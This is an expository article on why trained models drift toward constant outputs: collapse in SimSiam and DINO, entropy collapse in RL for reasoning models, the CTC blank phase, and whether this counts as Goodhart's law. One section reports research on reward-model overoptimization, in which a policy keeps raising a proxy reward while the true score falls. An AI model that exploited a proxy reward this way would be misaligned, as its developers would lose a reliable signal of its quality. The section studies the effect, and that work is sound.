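A model that has learned its task can still move back towards the optimal constant solution when its inputs change. Kang and colleagues tested image and text models on eight datasets, using three kinds of loss. They measured how unfamiliar each new set of inputs was by training a small classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the original model's predictions usually came to the optimal constant solution. The exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the model.

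They traced the effect to the size of the hidden states. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The biases and other constants then determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, the output from these constants alone was close to the optimal constant solution.

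It is unclear how far this mechanism applies to text generation. In a language model without an output bias, a final hidden state of zero would give every token the same probability instead of producing the unigram distribution. But many language models rescale the last hidden state to a standard size, and some then add a learned vector that could encode the token frequencies. The text model that Kang and colleagues tested classified reviews rather than generating text.

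Whether the drift is desirable depends on what the constant answer is. Kang and colleagues gave image classifiers a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer is to decline. A model trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because "no answer" was never the correct label in its training data, and it earned increasingly less than the reward-predicting model as the images became less familiar.

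A language model that returns to word frequencies on strange input spreads its probability over many words, which cross-entropy penalizes less than being confidently wrong. But greedy decoding would still print a common word. If developers want the model to decline to answer, they could train it on a loss for which declining is the best constant answer, as Kang and colleagues did with their rewards.

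## Constant outputs under other training objectives

In next-token prediction, a constant output can't reach the lowest possible loss if the next token depends on the context, so a model that keeps lowering its loss eventually has to use its input. Other training objectives don't guarantee this, so further training may not fix a constant output. For some objectives, a constant output already has the lowest possible loss, and for others, gradient descent can get stuck near one.

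### Two views of the same image

Some methods train image models without labels. They make two random variants of each photograph, called views, for example by cropping it in two ways. They train a network to give both views the same output vector, so that the vector describes the subject of the photograph rather than the details of the crop.

In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained a network called SimSiam with the loss $-\cos(p_1, z_2)$, the negative of the cosine similarity. Here $z_2$ is the network's output for one view of an image, and $p_1$ is a prediction of $z_2$ that a small predictor network makes from another view of the same image. The lowest possible loss is −1, and a network that outputs the same vector for every image can reach it, because the predictor only has to return that vector.

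SimSiam's training uses a step called stop-gradient, which treats $z_2$ as a fixed target and adjusts the weights only through $p_1$. The two views then swap roles. Chen and He trained the network with and without this step on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without it, the loss quickly reached −1 and the spread of the outputs fell to zero. A simple classifier trained on those outputs was right 0.1% of the time, no better than chance. With stop-gradient, the spread stayed near 0.022, about what 2,048 independent random numbers would give after scaling to unit length, and the classifier's accuracy was 67.7%.

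Low accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse. When Chen and He froze the predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was only 1.5%, but the loss also stayed high, so the network had failed to train rather than collapsed.

With stop-gradient, the constant output still has a loss of −1. Stop-gradient changes only the direction of the updates, and only when there is a predictor. Without one, the gradients of the two halves of the loss add up to half the original gradient, and SimSiam collapsed again.

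A network can also learn something useful before it collapses. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained networks to match images to label vectors that were also learned. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept falling. Language models usually follow the reverse order, giving a nearly constant answer early in training and stopping later.

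Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to images that the network can't match consistently to one class. Suppose one image has to match two label vectors that are a distance $D$ apart. The best it can do is sit halfway between them, which leaves a squared error of

$$2\left(\frac{D}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{2}$$

Moving the labels closer together reduces this error, which reaches zero only when they are identical. If every image matched a single label perfectly, the loss would already be zero and the labels could stay apart. In the researchers' experiment on handwritten digits, stop-gradient kept the labels apart and accuracy high, but the final loss was higher. The result comes from a single run of 200 passes through the data, and the researchers warn that collapse can still occasionally occur.

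*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) offers a theory of when such networks escape collapse, based on a linear model in which one force drives learning and another shrinks the outputs. The model learns if the ratio of the first force to the second is above 1 and collapses if it is below 1. Seven common ways of preventing collapse all work by changing this ratio.

### Making the constant output costly

Many current methods change the objective so that a constant output no longer has the lowest loss. Contrastive methods, which *ViTAMINS* (2026) describes alongside several alternatives, push the outputs for different images apart. They require many other images for comparison, either in a large batch or a stored memory.

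Meta instead trains its DINO models by having a "student" network match a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Both networks sort images into categories that aren't defined in advance. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation* (2025) explains that the original DINO centred the teacher's outputs so that no category could dominate, and sharpened them so that they didn't become uniform. Later versions use the Sinkhorn–Knopp method, which adjusts the teacher's outputs so that each category gets about the same share of a batch.

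Balanced targets make the constant output worse than an informed one. With $K$ categories, a student that gives every image the same probabilities $q$ has an average cross-entropy of

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln q_k \;\ge\; \ln K$$

A student that matches confident, varied targets can bring its loss close to zero. The constant output is now like the unigram distribution in next-token prediction, in that using the input can lower the loss further. Training could still stall at the constant output, because a teacher that gives every image the same scores produces uniform targets, and the student's loss on uniform targets can't fall below $\ln K$.

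The recipe for DINOv3 in *Growing to See* (2026) combines three rounds of this balancing with a second safeguard, the KoLeo term. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026), which uses the same pair of safeguards on microscope images, gives its formula as

$$L_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from one image's output to the nearest other output in the batch. If all outputs were identical, every distance would be zero and this term would be infinite.

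Longer training can still make a model worse in other ways. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) describes how the features for individual parts of an image deteriorate over long runs. Its remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between those features close to their values in an earlier copy of the model.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses neither a teacher nor stop-gradient. Its SIGReg penalty projects the outputs onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard bell curve. A constant output has no spread in any direction, so the penalty is high. Across many settings, lower training loss went with higher classification accuracy later, with a rank correlation of about 85%. In SimSiam without stop-gradient, by contrast, the lowest loss went with chance accuracy.

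SIGReg prevents partial collapse, in which the outputs vary but in too few directions, much less reliably than it prevents constant outputs. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 outputs that used only 32 of their 64 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize the penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches. Larger batches made the test stricter, but more random directions did not. In actual training, LeJEPA's outputs were also concentrated in far fewer dimensions than were available.

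### The highest expected reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model to raise the average reward for its responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. If $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities, the expected reward is

$$J = \pi_X + 0.8\,\pi_Y$$

Moving probability from Y or Z to X always raises $J$, so the model that maximizes $J$ answers X every time. A model trained with cross-entropy would instead learn to give the three answers in the same proportions as in the training text.

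To keep some variety, developers can add the entropy of the answers to the objective, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The best probabilities are then

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. With $\beta = 0.5$, X gets 55.4%, Y gets 37.1% and Z gets 7.5%.

If Y also earned a reward of 1, any split between X and Y would be optimal, but training would still favour the one that was more probable at the start. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that for a simple model with a separate logit for each answer, one step changes the logits by

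$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Starting from probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a step with $\eta = 1$ changes the logits of X, Y and Z by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. X becomes more likely relative to Y, even though the two are equally good.

### Falling entropy in reasoning models

Cui and colleagues measured this narrowing in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming. The rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so flaws in a learned reward model can't explain the result. Entropy fell sharply at first and then approached zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance.

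Performance $R$ closely followed a curve that depended only on the entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When the entropy falls to zero, $R$ reaches $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. They note that other training set-ups have produced different entropy patterns, so the curve may not hold in general.

Entropy and performance could both level off because the model has learned most of what it can from the problems, so the curve alone doesn't show that low entropy holds performance back. Experiments that keep entropy higher are better evidence. Cui and colleagues limited the updates on the tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running their method, reports average gains over standard training of 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 for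 a 32-billion-parameter one.

Some narrowing is still useful. When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, any probability the model gives to other answers is a chance of being wrong. Cui and colleagues also found that the models' most probable responses tended to earn higher rewards early in training, so concentrating on them was fairly safe. *PEAR* (2025) uses entropy as a signal for shortening a model's reasoning and reports that the model remains accurate.

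Variety seems more valuable at some points in a response than at others. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words linking the steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", had higher entropy than other tokens, and that models tended to check and correct themselves where entropy was high. Reducing variety can also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a larger fall in entropy went with a poorer match between confidence and accuracy.

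### One answer per prompt or one answer for all

A model with zero entropy on every prompt can still give answers that depend completely on its input. Suppose a model of the umbrella stall gets a reward of 1 for naming the day's sales correctly. The best policy is to say "0" on every dry day and "1" on every wet one. Its entropy is zero for each kind of weather, but its answer identifies the weather exactly and so carries $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of information about it. The model that minimizes cross-entropy gives varied answers, which carry only 0.23 nats about the weather.

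Always answering "0" is optimal only if "0" is the best answer in every kind of weather. At the stall it isn't, so raising the expected reward further should in principle stop the model from giving a constant answer. In practice, this can be extremely slow because the model learns from answers it has produced itself.

Suppose the model always gives "0" a probability of 99.7% and each other figure 0.1%. On wet days, "1" is right half the time and "0" a tenth of the time, so switching to "1" on those days would raise accuracy from 10% to 50%. But the formula for $\Delta z_i$ multiplies this advantage by the 0.1% probability of outputting "1", so the logit for "1" rises by only about 0.0004 per step at $\eta = 1$. If all the figures started with equal probabilities, it would rise by 0.0625.

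Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem because the training text contains the right answer whether or not the model would have produced it. For the same nearly constant model, the push on the logit for "1" on wet days would be about 0.5, more than a thousand times as strong. Sampling makes reinforcement learning harder still. Cui and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% would appear in fewer than 1% of those groups.

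### The blank phase in speech recognition

A speech recogniser divides a recording into short frames, usually far more than the transcript has letters. Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, is a way to train one without marking which frames belong to which letter. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol, the blank. The program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "hh-e-l-lo", with hyphens for blanks, becomes "hello".

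Many frame sequences reduce to the same transcript, and the loss adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$L = -\ln \sum_{s \to y}\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(s_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames, and the sum covers every sequence $s$ that reduces to the correct transcript $y$.

Early in training, CTC recognisers often output only blanks, so the transcript is empty. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, trace this to blanks being the most common symbol across all the correct output sequences. If the transcript is the single letter "a" and there are five frames, 15 sequences are correct. They contain 75 symbols, of which 40 are blanks and 35 are "a". With 100 frames, the share of blanks rises from 53% to 66%.

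If a network starts with equal output probabilities, all 15 sequences are equally likely, so the gradient on its output bias favours the blank. A language model learns token frequencies in a similar way, except that here the target shares depend on the network's own probabilities. As the blank becomes more probable, sequences with many blanks get more weight, which raises the blank's target share further. In the five-frame example, a network that ignores its input ends up giving the blank a probability of 72%. Always outputting "a" would give zero loss here, since "aaaaa" reduces to "a", but gradient descent starts in the other direction.

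### How recognisers leave the blank phase

Constant blanks do not minimize the loss. Suppose the target is the single letter "a", there are 100 frames, and the network gives the blank 99% probability and "a" 1% in each. The loss is about 0.98 nats, because the network spreads the probability of "a" evenly across the frames. If it predicted "a" in one frame and blanks in all the others, with certainty, the loss would be zero.

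Bluche, Kermorvant and colleagues (2016), in *La CTC et son intrigant label “blank”*, observed this in a handwriting recognition network. Its outputs were roughly uniform at first, then became almost entirely blank, and later developed short spikes for individual letters. Every correct sequence must contain the letters somewhere. Once one frame becomes a slightly better place for a letter, the targets for that letter in other frames fall, which increases the first frame's advantage.

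To place a spike, the network has to distinguish one frame from its neighbours. Zeyer and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting from equal probabilities, can lead a simple network that processes one frame at a time to a local minimum where the blank is the most probable output in every frame and every transcript is wrong. This happened even though the input frames clearly marked where the letter was, so a solution with no errors existed. Because the network was at a local minimum, more training with the same loss wouldn't help it.

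An LSTM, which can use the surrounding frames, learned a similar three-letter task perfectly at every length Zeyer and colleagues tried, though it learned more slowly with more frames per letter. Being able to represent the solution isn't enough for a model to learn it. In their simulation, a model with separate probabilities for each of 100 frames could have placed the spike exactly, but it ended up giving the blank more than 93% probability in every frame.

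On harder handwriting data, Bluche and colleagues found that the loss stayed for a long time at the level of a network that outputs only blanks. RMSProp, an optimiser that scales gradients much as Adam does, removed this plateau. Without the blank symbol, networks trained from scratch with CTC instead produced almost nothing but spaces, and their error rates exceeded 90%.

Zeyer and colleagues also changed the loss by dividing each symbol's probability by its average over all frames. This removes the advantage the blank gets from being common, much as centring does for DINO's categories. The network that saw one frame at a time then learned the task without errors. They caution that a poor estimate of the average can let another symbol dominate.

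A trained speech recogniser may output blanks in most frames and still work well. *Segmentation-free Goodness of Pronunciation* (2025) defines blank coverage as the average probability of the blank across frames. A perfect output with one non-blank frame in 100 has a blank coverage of 99%, so a high value doesn't show that the recogniser ignores the audio. High blank coverage can be a problem for applications that need the exact start and end times of each sound.

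Some newer recognisers rely less on the blank. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) examined one on 100 recordings and found that, given the correct transcript, only 34.2% of frames were almost certainly blank. Earlier theory had predicted 70% to 90%. The paper attributes the lower share to a training term that penalises confident predictions when they differ between altered versions of a recording. It didn't compare the recogniser with one trained without this term, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

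The effect of further training under each objective is:

| Objective | Typical constant output | Can using the input do better? | Effect of optimising the same quantity further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token cross-entropy | The token frequencies | Yes, if the context is informative | Usually cures it, sometimes after a long plateau |
| Agreement between two views of an image | Any fixed vector | No | Makes it permanent, unless the method adds a term that penalises it |
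| Expected reward | The same answer to every prompt | Yes, if different prompts have different best answers | Can cure it, but very slowly once other answers are rare; a single answer per prompt remains |
| CTC | Blanks in every frame | Yes | Usually cures it if the network can use surrounding frames; can leave a network that sees one frame at a time stuck |

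## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

A model that repeats "the" has a lower loss than an untrained model but is no more useful. That resembles Goodhart's law, but researchers use the name for several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. The proxy here is the cross-entropy loss. The goal is less obvious, because developers might want accurate probabilities, use of context or good text, and whether this is a case of Goodhart's law depends on which of these they want.

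### Four ways a measure can fail

In the regressional variant, choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant think this happens with any inexact measure. If a developer tries several settings and keeps the run with the lowest loss after 200 steps, that run has probably learned the token frequencies best, but it may use context no more than the others do. This example fits the variant only loosely, because Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model treats the proxy as the goal plus random noise, whereas learning the frequencies lowers the loss in every run.

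The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. If the constant answer fitted only this variant, calling it Goodhart's law would add little to the observation that loss and use of context are different things.

The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes a proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above its design limit, so its readings stop matching the damage. The constant answer doesn't fit this variant because its loss is in the middle of the range. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the loss starts near 10.8 nats and the constant answer is at about 7.6. Only models that use context reach the lowest losses, which are the extreme values here.

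Manheim and Garrabrant mention underfitting as a common source of extremal failures in machine learning, by which they mean that someone has fitted the measure too simply, such as by using a straight line for a relationship that curves outside the observed range. A language model that has learned only word frequencies also underfits, but its measure, cross-entropy, is a fixed formula and isn't fitted to data.

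The closest match is the causal Goodhart effect, in which someone changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related mistake, in which a measure has several causes and the goal is connected with only some of them. A model can lower its loss by using token frequencies or context. With a vocabulary like GPT-2's, setting the output bias to match the token frequencies would lower the starting loss by about 3.3 nats. Gradient descent produces much the same fall early in training. Token frequencies can't lower the loss any further than this, however, whereas a teacher could give everyone full marks.

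The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. In colonial India, for example, people supposedly bred cobras to collect the money that the authorities paid for dead ones. The hobbyist who wrote that a model "learns to cheat loss" was describing training in similar terms. But this variant doesn't apply, because gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss and has no competing aim.

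### A measure that equals the goal plus an error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. In this model, optimising means keeping only the options with the highest $M$. What happens to $G$ among those options depends on how common very large errors are.

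If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, very large errors are rare. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the average goal keeps rising. If the goal is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, keeping the top 10% of options raises the average goal from 0.5 to about 0.9. Stricter selection doesn't raise it further.

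With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, being too selective can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a share of roughly $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $M$ and $G$ over all of them. For a correlation of 0.9, this minimum is about half. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of at least 0.99995.

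The harm has a floor as long as the error is independent of the goal. A higher $G$ always makes a high $M$ more likely, so the chosen options can't be worse on average than a random choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. In their heavy-tailed example, the goal is never negative, and the largest errors tend to accompany its smallest values. If one keeps only options with $M$ above a high threshold $m$, the average goal is approximately

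$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale of the errors, and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 if $b$ is 3 and by 16 if $b$ is 5. The goal therefore heads for its minimum, and in this example it gets there faster when the error's tail is lighter. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome strong. They call it weak if the goal merely stops short of its maximum, and benign if the goal still reaches its maximum although the correlation fades.

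The fall in a language model's loss can be split into two parts in the same way. Let $q(x\mid c)$ be the probability the model gives to token $x$ in context $c$, and let $\bar q(x)$ be the average of its predictions over all contexts. The fall from uniform guessing is

$$\ln V - L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln V\bar q(x)\big]}_{\text{frequencies}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(x\mid c)}{\bar q(x)}\right]}_{\text{context}}$$

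The first part is the fall in loss the model would achieve by giving its average prediction every time. It can't exceed the gap between $\ln V$ and the unigram entropy. That gap is about 3.26 nats for NanoGPT's vocabulary with Zipf frequencies. The second part is zero if the model makes the same prediction in every context. If the goal is to use context, the first part counts as the error, and it is bounded, unlike the heavy-tailed errors that do the most damage.

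*Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture that reached a training loss of 2.99 after 98,000 steps on web text. Token frequencies account for at most 3.26 nats of its improvement, so at least 4.58 nats came from context.

### Why a lower loss means better probabilities

The main argument against invoking Goodhart's law is that cross-entropy is strictly proper. The expected loss of any model is

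$$L(q) = H(X\mid C) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\, q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big]$$

where $p(\cdot\mid c)$ stands for the true probabilities in context $c$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) uses this kind of identity to prove that the true distribution has the lowest possible loss.

The first term is the same for every model on the same text, so the expected loss and the average distance from the true probabilities rise and fall together. If the goal is accurate probabilities, lowering the expected loss always brings a model closer to it. Learning the token frequencies is progress by this standard, because they are closer to the true probabilities than uniform guesses are.

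This argument applies to the expected loss on new text, but training lowers the loss on a fixed collection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, with the training loss as the measure and performance on new data as the goal. Raschka's model overfitted when it began to memorise the short story it was trained on. Goodhart's law therefore fits the later passes, when the output looked fluent, better than the second pass, when the output was "and, and, and".

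A strictly proper loss has the right minimum, but gradient descent might not reach it. In practice, it usually gets past making the same prediction in every context, as it did in the GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues. The loss function stayed the same throughout those runs, so optimising it further was enough to fix the problem.

### When more optimisation makes the output worse

Training against a reward model can have the opposite result. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. Developers use it to train a language model because asking people about every response would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of taking this training too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

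To avoid the cost of human judgements, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the language model, they used the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, $d$. The gold score $R$ followed

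$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy score, meanwhile, keeps going up.

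Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Regressional effects alone can't explain the decline if the noise is well behaved, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal effects. Optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as very long ones, and the proxy scores them inaccurately. The gold model is a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

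Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point acted much like stopping training early. A later result suggests that such a penalty isn't always reliable. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise a 2024 proof that, if rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward.

Stopping sooner would have protected the gold score in these experiments. Stopping a language model's training in the word-frequency stage would instead leave the model giving nearly the same answer to every prompt.

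### How much of the falling loss needs no context

The argument in favour of invoking Goodhart's law concerns people who treat a falling loss as evidence that a model is learning to read. With the Zipf estimate and the final loss from *Nothing from Something*, the share of the fall that needs no context is

$$\frac{10.83 - 7.57}{10.83 - 2.99} = \frac{3.26}{7.84} \approx 42\%$$

This is close to the rough estimate for GPT-2 Large, and it changes little with vocabulary size. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports losses of 3.37 nats with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and 3.12 with about 196,000, on the same collection of web text. The same calculation for these vocabularies, again with Zipf frequencies, gives about 44% and 42%.

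Pythia and GPT-2 matched token frequencies most closely within the first 0.2% of training. Their loss curves therefore show a large part of the total improvement very early, when the models still make little use of the preceding text. If developers set the output bias to the token frequencies before training, the share of improvement that comes from learning those frequencies drops to zero, although the finished model may be much the same.

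Early loss can also mislead developers who use it to choose between training settings. In experiments by Kosson and colleagues, the GPT-2 run without warm-up had a lower loss early on but did worse in the end. Early loss is the proxy here and final loss is the goal, so a developer who chose between the settings after a short trial would have picked the worse one.

The case is stronger when the measure is the error rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent. A warning sign appears on 200 payments, and 80 of those are frauds. A model that always answers "no fraud" is wrong on 1% of payments. A model that flags every payment with the sign catches 80 frauds, but it misses 20 and wrongly flags 120, so it is wrong on 1.4%. Most payments with the sign are legitimate, so a model that sees only the sign gets the lowest possible error rate by always answering "no fraud". Optimizing harder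 for the error rate would never make that model use the sign.

On the same payments, cross-entropy favors a model that uses the sign. The best constant answer gives fraud a probability of 1% and has a loss of 0.056 nats. The best model that uses the sign gives fraud a probability of 40% when the sign is present and 0.2% when it is absent, which halves the loss to 0.028 nats. If the bank then turns these probabilities into yes-or-no answers by taking the likelier one, it gets "no fraud" every time. Greedy decoding can hide a language model's use of context in the same way.

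The claim that more optimisation stops a model from giving the constant answer is weaker for models with limited capacity. A strictly proper loss is lowest at the true probabilities, but a model can reach that minimum only if it can represent them. Michaelov and colleagues suggest this may be why small models' predictions stay closer to word frequency. If a model's design prevents it from using the context at all, the constant answer is the best it can do.

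Early stopping has a similar effect for a different reason. A developer with little computing power may stop training soon after the steep part of the loss curve. The model would still have to use context to reach the true minimum, but training ends before it gets close.

### The objective and the goal

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) separates the gap between a trained model and its objective from the gap between that objective and what the developers want, which makes these cases easier to sort. People often assume that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. Maier and colleagues call this the objective satisfaction assumption and argue that it is almost never true, however well the developers choose the objective.

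If $\hat f$ is the trained model and $f^*$ is the best possible predictor, the excess loss splits into

$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights for the training data. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. Approximation error arises when the model's design rules out the best predictor.

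At the umbrella stall, the best constant answer has an excess loss of 0.226 nats. If a model could use the weather but its training stopped too soon, all of this excess would be optimisation error. If the model had no way to read the weather, the excess would be approximation error, and further training would not reduce it. Estimation error is a less likely cause, since a model with too little data tends to overfit to chance patterns rather than give a constant answer.

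The word-frequency stage of a healthy run therefore reflects a gap between the model and its objective. A data fault instead creates a gap between the objective and what the developer intended. In the forum code that appeared to compare predictions with the wrong targets, predicting token frequencies nearly minimized the loss as written, but that loss wasn't the objective the poster had in mind. The same is true of objectives that a constant output minimizes.

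Maier and colleagues use the distinction to argue that both gaps are unavoidable, and that developers can't find out in advance where further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system begins to do harm. They conclude that such optimisation needs a principled limit, and suggest stopping early or restricting the model's capacity.

Either measure would make a constant answer more likely in a small language model. This doesn't refute their conclusion, which concerns highly capable systems under strong optimisation, but it limits how far their argument applies here. They think strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default because nobody can describe the error for complex human preferences. In next-token prediction, however, developers can count tokens to calculate the most that frequencies could contribute.

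### Models with equal loss and different abilities

A low loss can be a poor guide to how well a model will do on other tasks, even when the model uses context well. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared models that had almost the same loss but performed differently on such tasks. The models learned to fill in hidden words. In one set of experiments, the text came from an artificial grammar, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. They trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states to identify parts of the grammar.

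| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an extra objective that harms later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table, a hypothetical model, had the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. The researchers tested it by using the true probabilities in place of hidden states. These probabilities are enough to predict the missing word, but they don't represent the grammar in a form that a simple classifier can use.

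The researchers designed the extra objective to cause trouble, so the table shows what is possible more than what is typical. Ordinary training methods on real text produced smaller differences. Two models trained on novels both reached a loss of 1.85, one with standard safeguards against overfitting and one without. After further training on two language tests, the model with safeguards was right 84.4% and 90.8% of the time, and the other 83.0% and 89.5%.

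Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept improving after the loss had levelled off, and that larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss. Among models with equal loss, the better ones tended to be in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They suggest that ordinary training favours such regions, which would explain why models with a low loss usually have useful hidden states, even though a model can reach a low loss without them.

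None of this makes a constant answer look good. Two models that both give the true probabilities use context equally well, whatever their hidden states contain. But when the loss is above its minimum, models with equal loss can also differ in their predictions. For example, the stall model that was overconfident on dry days used the weather, yet had nearly the same loss as the best constant answer.

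A hobby project shows the same problem with a different goal. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) compares home-trained models with OpenAI's small GPT-2. Some of the home-trained models had a lower loss on held-out text, but OpenAI's model followed instructions better after both kinds were trained on examples of instructions. Thomas later fixed a bug in the comparison, which changed the order of the home-trained models, but OpenAI's still did better. One possible reason, which the comparison doesn't test, is that the held-out text was more like the home-trained models' training data than like OpenAI's.

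These are exceptions to a fairly reliable pattern. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites several studies in which models with a lower training loss on high-quality text tended to do better on later tasks. Liu and colleagues also describe training loss and later task performance as generally strongly correlated.

### Which facts decide the question

For ordinary next-token training, the case against calling this Goodhart's law is stronger. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, optimisation has to break a relationship between the proxy and the goal. Here the relationship starts weak and gets stronger with optimisation, because a model that has learned the token frequencies can lower its loss further only by using context. A model that predicts only the most frequent token is therefore better described as unfinished in its training than as an example of Goodhart's law.

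Goodhart's law does apply when people judge or choose models by a number that hardly reflects the models' use of context, such as when they rank short runs by early loss or report accuracy on data where one answer is very common. It can also apply to training itself if the program computes the wrong loss, or if the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new text rises.

The most informative test is whether the loss on new text, with correctly paired data, falls clearly below the unigram entropy. Until it does, a run that will turn out well can look identical to one with scrambled targets. If some other objective keeps improving while the outputs depend less on the input, as in SimSiam without stop-gradient, the proxy has diverged from the goal.
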